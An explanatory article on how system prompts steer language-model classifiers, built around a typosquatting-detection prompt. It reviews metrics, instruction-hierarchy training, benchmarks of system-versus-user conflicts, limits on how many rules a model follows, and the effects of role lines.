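# System prompts that tell a language model how to classify, and how reliably the model follows them

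## What a prompted classifier is and what its system prompt contains

A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model that sorts inputs into categories using written instructions, with no training for that particular task. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The older way to build one is to collect many examples that people have labelled and adjust a statistical model until its output matches their labels. For a prompted classifier, the developer instead writes a system prompt, which usually gives the model a role, rules for telling the categories apart and a format for the answer.

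### How a language model returns a label

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are often several characters long, and computes the probability of each token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model can classify without a special component because the preceding text can make a label the most likely continuation. For example, after an instruction to answer True or False, followed by a domain name, the next token is normally "True" or "False", which another program can read.

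The instructions normally sit in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's input that tells the model what to do and how. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that system instructions usually come before all the messages in the conversation. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* lists what a system prompt can set, including the system's role, its tone, what it should avoid and the format of its responses. In a classifier, the system prompt stays the same from one request to the next, and only the item to be labelled changes.

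The model still receives everything as one sequence. Willison (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's software accepts the parts of a prompt separately but then joins them with special tokens in between. A rule in a system prompt is therefore more text that shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and the computer does not execute it as it would a line of program code.

The result is also not perfectly repeatable. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) sent identical requests about domain names to five open models twice, using the setting meant to remove randomness from token choice. The two verdicts differed in 0.4% to 6.1% of the pairs, depending on the model.

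### Typosquatting

Typosquatting is the registration of a web domain that imitates a known one, usually through a small misspelling, so that people who mistype or misread the address reach the wrong site, which may copy the real one and collect their passwords. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) lists the usual slips as a missing letter, an extra letter, two swapped letters, a neighbouring key, or a forgotten dot after "www". It distinguishes typosquatting from combosquatting, which leaves the brand name intact and adds a word to it, as in `example-secure.com`. Combosquatting seems to be more common. The paper's detection system, also called DomainLynx, flagged 34,359 of about 2.1 million names that were new in January 2024, and classed 68% of the flagged names as combosquats and 17% as typosquats.

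WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, handled more than 6,200 domain name disputes in 2025, its highest number on record. In one of them, someone using the disputed domain had nearly diverted 800,000 US dollars to a fraudulent bank account. AI companies have become targets too. *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* (Jungco, 2026) reported that the company Island had found 186 look-alikes of AI domains, some of which led to browser hijackers.

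### Welch's system prompt

*Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (Welch, 2025) includes a complete system prompt for detecting typosquatting domains. Welch wrote the prompt with ChatGPT by trial and error, but doesn't show the earlier versions or explain why this one was chosen. The prompt was part of an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, though Welch also tested the models without fine-tuning.

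It begins with a role line: "You are an advanced cybersecurity analyst specializing in detecting typosquatting attacks." This was standard advice at the time. In 2025 Anthropic called assigning a role the most powerful use of a system prompt and promised that it would improve accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends a role, but says only that it focuses the model's behaviour and tone.

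The next part of the prompt is the task, which is to determine whether a given domain is "designed to mislead users by imitating a well-known, legitimate domain". Read literally, this requires the model to judge someone's purpose from a string of characters alone.

The first group of checks concerns single characters. The model is told to measure how much two domains differ using Levenshtein or Damerau-Levenshtein distance. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The Damerau version also counts a swap of two adjacent characters as one step. The model is also told to look for look-alike replacements, such as a zero for the letter "o", and for swapped, missing or extra characters.

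Standard typosquatting filters use edit distance to flag a name that is within one or two edits of a real one, according to *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a study of invented names for add-ons to AI agents. Welch's prompt sets no such threshold. It also doesn't supply the genuine domain, so the model has to recall that domain from memory before it can compare the two.

Other prompts for the same task fill that gap. The DomainLynx prompt, for example, includes a list of legitimate domains, which the system finds by searching a database of 100,000 popular names for those most similar to the input. When Chiba and colleagues added this search, the share of fake domains in the test set that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 detected rose from 49.5% to 84.2%. With the stronger GPT-4o, it rose only from 93.1% to 96.1%, perhaps because that model had already memorized more of the legitimate domains.

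The second group of checks is a list of typo patterns, each with examples. The table gives Welch's examples and adds the Levenshtein distance between each fake and the domain it imitates.

| Pattern | Fake domain | Genuine domain | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | `go0gle.com` | `google.com` | 1 |
| Omission | `gogle.com` | `google.com` | 1 |
| Addition | `gooogle.com` | `google.com` | 1 |
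| Homoglyph (look-alike characters) | `rnicrosoft.com` | `microsoft.com` | 2 |
| Common misspelling | `facbook.com` | `facebook.com` | 1 |
| Changed ending | `paypal.co` | `paypal.com` | 1 |
| Phonetic similarity | `nutelix.com` | `netflix.com` | 2 |
| Deceptive addition | `apple-support.com` | `apple.com` | 8 |
| Deceptive addition | `bankofamerica-login.com` | `bankofamerica.com` | 6 |

The last two rows are combosquats, which Welch counts as typosquatting. A filter with a limit of two edits would let both through, so the distance check and the pattern list conflict on these names, and the prompt has no instruction on which should take priority.

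After the patterns, the prompt lists a check for visual and phonetic similarity and another for deceptive prefixes, suffixes and endings. A text model receives tokens rather than images or sounds, so its judgment that "rn" looks like "m" has to come from associations in its training text. The checks overlap a good deal. For example, `go0gle.com` is one edit from the original, contains a look-alike replacement, matches a listed pattern and looks like the real name. The prompt doesn't specify how many checks a domain must fail, and it doesn't give any check more weight than the others.

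The prompt ends with an instruction to answer True if the domain is a typosquat and False if the model detects no intentional deception. It adds that further details are not "required", which is weaker than forbidding them. Chiba and colleagues were stricter in their 2026 experiments, demanding a fixed data format with one true-or-false value and no prose. Anthropic advises developers to enforce the choice of label in software, using a feature that restricts the model's response to a list of valid labels. A bare True doesn't show a security analyst which check produced it. The DomainLynx prompt also calls for the type of squatting and the legitimate domain under attack.

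### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

To score a classifier, a researcher compares its verdicts with reference labels, the answers that count as correct. Suppose a test contains 100 domains, of which 20 are typosquats and 80 are genuine. The classifier answers True for 24 of them. Sixteen of those are typosquats (true positives) and eight are genuine (false positives). It has missed four typosquats (false negatives) and rightly passed 72 genuine domains (true negatives). Following the formulas in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the scores are:

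- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (16 + 72) / 100 = 88%.
- Precision, the share of flagged domains that really are typosquats: 16 / 24 = 67%.
- Recall, the share of typosquats that the classifier flagged: 16 / 20 = 80%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 73%.

Accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. A program that answered False every time would score 80% on this test and catch nothing. The imbalance is far greater in live traffic, where DomainLynx flagged only 1.6% of the new names it processed. Accuracy can also mislead when a test contains only one class. Chiba and colleagues report 94.7% accuracy for their system with Llama-3-70B, but all 1,649 domains in that test set were fakes, so the figure is equal to recall and does not account for false alarms.

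### Accuracy and adherence

All four scores are calculated by comparing verdicts with labels, without using the rules in the system prompt. Adherence is the degree to which the verdicts follow from those rules. A classifier can score well without following the rules, and vice versa.

A model can correctly answer False for `whatsapp.com` simply because the name occurs so often in its training text as the address of the real service, without using any distance or pattern. Welch's test set included genuine domains of well-known brands, such as WhatsApp and Chevron, and models know many such domains. When Chiba and colleagues asked their five models for the official domains of 64 brands, the models named between 54 and 61 correctly. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four commercial models to list 50 domains for each of 36 brands. The best on this task,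 Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced lists that were on average 82% correct from memory alone. Neither result proves that recognition decides the verdicts, and Chiba and colleagues caution that the models' answers establish recall but not which associations influence a judgment about a threat. But a model could use recognition as a shortcut, and a high accuracy score cannot rule that out. A model could also identify some of the fakes without analysing them. For instance, Welch's prompt includes `gogle.com` as an example, so a model could simply match it to the list.

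Conversely, a genuine domain can fit the rules for a fake. Google owns `google-web.com`, as Mashood and Nabeel note, but a program that correctly applied the pattern for deceptive additions would probably flag it, because it consists of a famous name, a hyphen and a plausible extra word, like `apple-support.com`. Companies register such names to keep them from attackers or to launch a product. According to Firstpost, Google also secured 32 misspelt domains, including `go0gle.com`, the first fake on Welch's list of patterns.

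Welch ran into this problem when the best fine-tuned model flagged `duke-energy.com`, the real address of the utility Duke Energy, as a typosquat. Welch attributes the error to the domain's structural similarity to common typosquatting techniques. If so, the model applied the pattern as written and got the wrong answer, but a one-word verdict cannot confirm that explanation.

More careful rules would not fix errors of this kind, because the model lacks information about who registered the domain. Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a given domain belonged to a given brand. The models recognised only 8% to 26% of the brands' own domains from the name alone, but 67% to 80% when they had access to registration records.

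If the model relies on recognition rather than its prompt's rules, editing a rule, for instance to stop flagging changed endings, will not change the verdicts as the operator expects. Recognition is also likely to be weaker for obscure brands, which attackers also imitate. About 61% of the names that DomainLynx flagged imitated sites ranked between 10,000th and 100,000th in popularity.

The accuracy score for Welch's prompt therefore leaves several questions open. Does it matter that the prompt tells the model it is a cybersecurity analyst? When the prompt defines a category, does the model use that definition or what it already associates with the name? Can it compute an edit distance when it processes tokens, not letters? How does it combine several overlapping checks into a single True or False? Would a developer with some labelled examples do better to train the model than to keep rewriting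 its instructions?

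## How a system prompt influences the output, and how many rules it can carry

A system prompt shifts the probability of each label, so even a clear rule makes the right label more likely but does not guarantee it. The more rules a prompt contains, the less likely the model is to follow all of them, although models released in 2026 seem to follow more rules at once than those from early 2025.

### From system text to label

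Software joins the parts of a prompt into one sequence using a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the source of each part with special tokens. In a typical template, one marker opens the system text, another opens the user's message, and a third opens the model's answer. In Welch's classifier, the system part contains the checks and the user part contains a domain name.

Some templates mark system text more clearly than others. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, noted that the template for DeepSeek's R1 model puts the system text in front of the conversation, with no token to identify it. The template for Meta's Llama 3 has such a token. They concluded that system prompts had not been a major priority for DeepSeek. R1 did poorly on many of their tests.

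In the usual notation, P(y | s, x) is the probability of label y given the system text s and the input x. If the model can answer only True or False, the two probabilities add up to 1. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of their ratio, make it easy to compare them:

ℓ(s, x) = ln [ P(True | s, x) / P(False | s, x) ]

A positive value favours True, a negative value favours False, and zero means both are equally likely. Changing the system text from s to s′ shifts the log-odds by ℓ(s′, x) − ℓ(s, x).

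Suppose a developer adds a rule that raises the log-odds of True by 1.39 for every domain, which multiplies the odds by four. The table shows the effect on three domains, using invented probabilities.

| Domain | P(True) before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | P(True) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `whatsapp.com` | 2% | −3.89 | −2.51 | 8% |
| `duke-energy.com` | 30% | −0.85 | 0.54 | 63% |
| `go0gle.com` | 90% | 2.20 | 3.58 | 97% |

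Only `duke-energy.com` crosses 50%, so if the software always picks the likelier token, only that verdict changes. The new verdict is wrong, because the domain is genuine. If the software instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model will still answer False for `duke-energy.com` 37% of the time. A larger shift would make False rarer, but no finite shift would bring its probability to zero.

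In reasoning mode, the system text also affects the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. The probability of a label is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(y | s, x) = Σᵣ P(r | s, x) · P(y | s, x, r)

A rule can therefore make the model more likely to write out a check, and it can also change the label that follows.

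### Readiness to flag and ability to discriminate

The rule in the example raises the log-odds of True by the same amount for every domain, so it makes the classifier more likely to answer True but no better at telling fake domains from genuine ones. A useful rule would raise the log-odds only for fake domains.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, has a separate measure for each of these effects. Let H be the classifier's recall and F the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The measures are:

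- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F). A higher value means that the classifier separates the two classes better.
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A lower value means that it flags more readily.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports response bias (the criterion) and discriminability for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones, which resembles classification with two labels. The vaguest system prompts only named a priority, such as safety. Clearer ones gave conditions, and the clearest also gave a default for uncertain cases. From the vaguest to the clearest, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while discriminability barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. These averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of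 safe ones with the vaguest prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% with the clearest.

Some of that shift came directly from the prompts' wording, since one of the defaults was to refuse when unsure. But the criterion had already fallen to 0.44 with prompts that gave conditions and no default. The evidence on the newest models is thin, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study.

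In the same experiment, prompts made two behaviours more likely without guaranteeing either. Prompts that told the models to put higher-level instructions first raised the share of responses that visibly did so from 1.3% to 9.1%. That multiplies the odds by about 7.5, but more than 90% of responses still did not visibly do it. Prompts that called for clarifying questions raised the share of responses that asked them from 32.3% to 47.4%. Neither behaviour suited every request, so neither share should have reached 100%.

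Mu and colleagues also tried to amplify the effect of the system text. In a method called classifier-free guidance, software computes the token probabilities with and without that text and then exaggerates the difference. With two labels, the formula reduces to:

ℓ_γ = ℓ₀ + γ (ℓₛ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the log-odds without the system text, ℓₛ is the log-odds with it, and γ = 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour. Raising γ to 1.6 improved the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.3% to 78.8% on a test with distracting material in the conversation. So in many of the failed cases, the system text was probably already shifting the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough.

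### How models learn that system text takes precedence

Developers generally want the system prompt to override anything that contradicts it. Mu and colleagues point out that no code enforces this precedence in a language model. The model learns it from training examples, so it can accidentally let other text override the system prompt. People often compare this precedence to privileges on a computer, but there, code stops an ordinary user from overruling an administrator.

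Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of training in 2024 and called the ordering an instruction hierarchy. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-priority instructions that fit with higher-priority ones and ignore those that conflict. OpenAI now ranks instructions, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, tool. "System" text comes from OpenAI itself, and an application's instructions go in a developer message, so a prompt like Welch's would rank second. Tool text is what an outside program returns, such as search results.

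Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that the i-th message allows, counting from the highest priority. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

For example, if the developer allows only True or False and the user demands an essay, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's demand. If the developer asks for one sentence and the user asks for French, the model should write one sentence in French. The formula describes the goal of training, and the model does not compute these sets. In a classifier, the text to be labelled may contain instructions, which the model should treat as material to classify.

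Developers train precedence in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model system prompts, user messages and good responses, and adjust the weights to make those responses more likely. In preference training, they supply a good and a bad response to the same messages, and adjust the weights to favour the good one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

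Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on easy tasks, such as including a given word, so that a failure would point to a problem with prioritizing instructions rather than with ability. A second model wrote the conflicting lower-priority messages during training, and short programs graded the responses. Some tasks looked forbidden but were allowed, which kept the model from learning to refuse everything. The model's score rose from 84% to 95% on a test of conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in general chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66% after the training.

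Other methods from 2026 change the examples or the objective:

- *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* builds preference pairs from two text-processing instructions. Programs carry out both instructions, which produces the two responses without a human or a model having to write them.
- *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system prompt as a constraint. Training then makes the response as useful to the user as possible within that limit, instead of combining both aims into one score.
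- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of priority, which means that the model has to learn the right order for ten pairs of levels.

All of these methods teach models to rank the sources of their instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most models learn fewer than five levels, because training fixes the role labels, and that it's unclear whether they can generalise to more. Every check in Welch's prompt has the same source, so this training doesn't determine which check should take priority when two disagree.

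### When system and user instructions conflict

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested how well six models respected the order of priority. In one example, the system prompt required at least 10 sentences and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than 5 sentences about a trip to Japan. Geng and colleagues combined 100 writing tasks with six such contradictions, each in both directions, to make 1,200 test cases, and also wrote longer versions of the prompts. A program checked which instruction each response satisfied.

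The table gives the results for the short prompts. The last column is for system text that added "You must always follow this constraint".

| Model | Follows one instruction alone | Follows system text in a conflict | With added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
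| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The models could follow the instructions, but most did not prioritize the system prompt. They also rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama-70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of its responses.

The content of an instruction also mattered. When both instructions were in the user's message, all six models preferred lower case to capitals and more sentences to fewer. Geng and colleagues then attributed the two instructions to sources of unequal standing, such as a majority and a minority of experts. Among responses that satisfied exactly one instruction, GPT-4o mini followed the majority's instruction in 77.8% of cases, compared with only 47.5% for the system's instruction in the earlier test. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 14.4%. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn about social authority from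 their original training text, but learn about system and user roles only later. The comparison isn't quite even, because the expert instructions shared one message, but it shows that putting an instruction in the system prompt was a weak signal of priority for these models.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user instructions, running each conflict five times. The models followed the system instructions in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.1%, but Qwen 3 235B reached only 60.4%. Many of these conflicts concern topics or tools, so the test differs from Geng and colleagues', but the category closest to theirs, which covers the language, wording and format of the response, averages 84.5%. The failure in *Control Illusion* is therefore no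 longer typical of leading models, though it persists in some weaker ones.

The strength of the wording still matters. On 99 shared test situations, the average rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system text also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When the text prescribed an exact refusal as well, the average was 85.0%, but the model then had to give that refusal to pass.

### Following realistic system prompts

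A domain name seldom contradicts a classifier's instructions, so for Welch's prompt, the model ignoring the system prompt matters more than the input conflicting with it. Mu and colleagues studied both problems. They collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where people publish custom assistants, and examined the guardrails in them. They use "guardrail" to mean an instruction that a response either meets or breaks, such as "Respond only in English" but not "be humorous."

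Their benchmark uses 14 of these prompts. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or plainly conflicts with it, and about half of the cases add a list of banned words. In 504 distractor cases, the conversation contains 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134. GPT-4o was also tested, and passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and 54.6% of the distractor cases. The reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3% and 81.5%.

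In a separate test, Mu and colleagues placed the same formatting instructions either in the system text or at the start of the user's message. Most of the commercial and instruction-tuned models did worse when the instructions were in the system text, even though nothing conflicted with them. GPT-4o satisfied all the instructions in 78.1% of cases when they were in the system text and 84.3% when they were in the user's message. For DeepSeek V3 the figures were 72.8% and 83.8%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro they were almost equal. Models that follow a user's instructions well evidently do not always follow system text as well.

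By 2026 the pattern was less uniform. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. The share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and did not clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer can't know which position works better for a model without testing it.

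Mu and colleagues then tried to improve reliability with training data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about five compatible and five conflicting user messages for each of 1,850 realistic system prompts, and used GPT-4o to generate good responses. For preference training, they paired about 10,000 of the good responses with worse ones from a small Mistral model. They combined all of this with data from other sources.

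The full training raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.3% to 66.9% on the handwritten cases, from 61.9% to 81.0% on the distractor cases, and from 66.2% to 83.8% on formatting instructions in system text. The small model then beat GPT-4o mini on all five of the paper's main benchmarks. Some of these gains depended on the preference pairs, since supervised fine-tuning alone had cut the distractor score to 29.2%. Seeing bad responses may have helped because a response usually either clearly follows a guardrail or clearly breaks it.

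Later models score higher before extra training. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of the handwritten cases and 88% of the distractor cases before their extra training, and 89% and 95% after it.

### The number of rules

Mu and colleagues tested how many rules a model could handle at once by adding between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required specific text under a particular condition. They triggered every rule in turn, and a model passed only if it responded correctly to all of them. Each model made 100 attempts at each number of rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The test involved no contradictory instructions or long documents. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues had collected contained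 5.1 guardrails on average, and many contained more.

Arithmetic explains part of the decline. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 95%, that is 77% for 5 rules and 36% for 20. To follow all 20 rules 95% of the time, the model would have to follow each one 99.7% of the time.

The assumption that rules fail independently matters a great deal. A model that follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time could follow all 20 in 95% of responses if the failures all fell on the same responses, or in none if each failure fell on a different one. In practice, one rule can make another easier or harder to follow. For instance, requiring a short answer makes it easier to avoid banned words but harder to include required ones.

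Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested the assumption by comparing how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed each of 22 instructions alone and in all 231 possible pairs. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the rest, they report that about 12% failed more often than independence predicts. For example, the model never gave exactly five bullet points together with a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible. It followed some other instructions better together than alone.

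They also combined up to 20 instructions at random. The average share of instructions followed fell from about 96% for a single instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures make the models look weaker than they are, because 20 instructions drawn from a pool of 22 will almost always include some that contradict each other. The instruction to output JSON by itself rules out nine others.

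Eliav used rules that are easier to combine. Each model had to write a short essay that met five fixed requirements, such as a given first word and number of paragraphs, plus a list of words to include or avoid. The table shows how often each model followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
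| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The decline is steeper than compounding alone would produce. If the model's failures on different rules are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's score for 10 rules implies that it followed each one 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of responses, but it did so in only 24%, which implies a rate of 96.5% per rule. The rate fell even though the average rule was easier in the longer lists, where the five harder fixed requirements made up a smaller share. So adding rules seems to make the model less likely to follow each one, as well as giving it more chances to fail.

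The number of rules can predict well how reliably a model follows them when the rules are of similar kinds. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten models on up to ten instructions for text and six for code. A simple statistical model using only the number of instructions predicted performance with an error of about 10%, even for combinations that were not in its training data. The number is a weaker predictor across different kinds of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews AgentIF, a benchmark of instructions from real AI agents, on which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. On another benchmark, AdvancedIF, which has up to 20 criteria per conversation, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of cases.

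Measured compliance also depends on how it is checked. In a ten-instruction test that Kutomanov describes, a judge model passed 65.7% of the responses, while a program that checked the same instructions passed only 21.3%.

Kutomanov's own experiment avoids many of these complications. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules don't interact and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. The difficulty therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

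Newer models can probably follow more rules before performance declines than those Mu and colleagues tested. Scores in that test approached zero within 20 rules, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed all 20 of Eliav's rules in most responses and collapsed only between 40 and 80. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Mu and colleagues' rules came into play over a conversation, while Eliav's applied to one essay. But GPT-5-Mini's higher scores on Mu and colleagues' other tests also suggest improvement. These rule counts don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may handle more rules before declining.

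Welch's prompt contains roughly a dozen checks. In Eliav's test, the better 2026 models could usually follow that many rules. An essay fails if it breaks any rule, but Welch's checks overlap, so the model can miss one and still correctly answer True for a fake such as `go0gle.com`.

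## What the role line changes

Welch's prompt opens by telling the model that it is an advanced cybersecurity analyst. This role line gives no rule for sorting domains, but it can still affect the verdicts. It could make the classifier more accurate, or make it flag more or fewer domains without getting better at telling fake names from genuine ones. It could also change the style of the answer and how often the model gives one. Researchers have mostly studied these effects on exam questions, open-ended advice and hate speech, so their results only partly apply to domain names.

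### Effect on accuracy

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tests of a role, or persona. M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with role p, and M(∅, T) is its accuracy with no role.

- Expertise advantage: for an expert role, M(p, T) − M(∅, T) should be zero or more.
- Robustness: for the worst of a set of irrelevant roles, such as names, the same difference should be zero.
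- Fidelity: roles with more relevant expertise should score higher. The measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (the reverse of the expected order) to 1 (exactly the expected order).

One study tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole task, such as "expert in biology". A model wrote other roles to fit each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization".

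Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none when given moderately specialised roles written for each question. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many when given the most specialised roles. Across all models and tasks, the fixed roles produced no significant gain. Welch's role line is a fixed role, since it is the same for every domain.

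The models did worse on robustness. Adding a name or a favourite colour significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour, but irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

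Fidelity was weak, with each step up in education or specialisation adding less than one percentage point. If that holds for domain names, the word "advanced" in Welch's role line has very little effect.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the role pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This is speculative, but it would matter for a classifier that recognises `whatsapp.com` from memory. They tested fairly small open models. Neither study gives much reason to expect a fixed role line to raise accuracy.

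The results for open-ended questions are similar. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions under four conditions. One used no role and another used a general expert role. In the other two, software chose from 38 detailed roles, including a cybersecurity analyst, either by text similarity alone or with a second model making the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition produced them.

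| Condition | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |
| Role chosen by similarity and a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

Roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and accuracy barely changed. The detailed roles chosen with a model's help did best on requests for advice, while having no role did best on requests for an explanation. Welch's classifier answers only True or False, so only the accuracy column applies directly to it. Depth and clarity would matter if the prompt also asked for an explanation that a security analyst could read.

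### Effect on the threshold for flagging

A role can change many of a model's verdicts while barely changing its accuracy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues had six open models answer a political questionnaire in the roles of up to 200,000 invented people. For each model, they selected 100 extreme roles from each corner of a chart with a left-right economic axis and an authoritarian-libertarian social axis. The models then took on those roles and labelled content as hateful or harmless.

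For the three text models, which labelled 10,000 statements, average accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.3 points higher with roles than without. The table compares two opposite corners of the chart. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and flagging rates.

| Model | Role | Flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authoritarian right | 28.9% | 68.7% | 18% | 79.2% |
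| Llama 3.1 8B | Libertarian left | 31.3% | 72.0% | 20% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Authoritarian right | 29.1% | 74.2% | 17% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Libertarian left | 32.5% | 79.6% | 19% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 73.8% | 20% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Libertarian left | 36.7% | 83.5% | 24% | 77.9% |

Between the two corners, recall rises by 3 to 10 points while accuracy falls by about one. Harmless statements outnumber hateful ones by more than three to one in this test, so a small increase in the false positive rate outweighs a larger gain in recall. For Llama 3.1 8B, almost the only change is in the threshold. The criterion falls from 0.22 to 0.13, while discriminability stays at about 1.4. For the 70B model, the criterion falls from 0.11 to −0.13, and discriminability also rises, from 1.49 to 1.69.

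The shift can also depend on the text being classified. In a further test on 688 hateful posts about political groups, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of attacks on liberals when given left-wing roles and 51.0% when given right-wing roles. It flagged 63.1% of attacks on right-wingers in left-wing roles and 75.9% in right-wing roles. These differences run in opposite directions, so an overall flagging rate would partly hide them. The roles were deliberately extreme, and a professional role may have a smaller effect.

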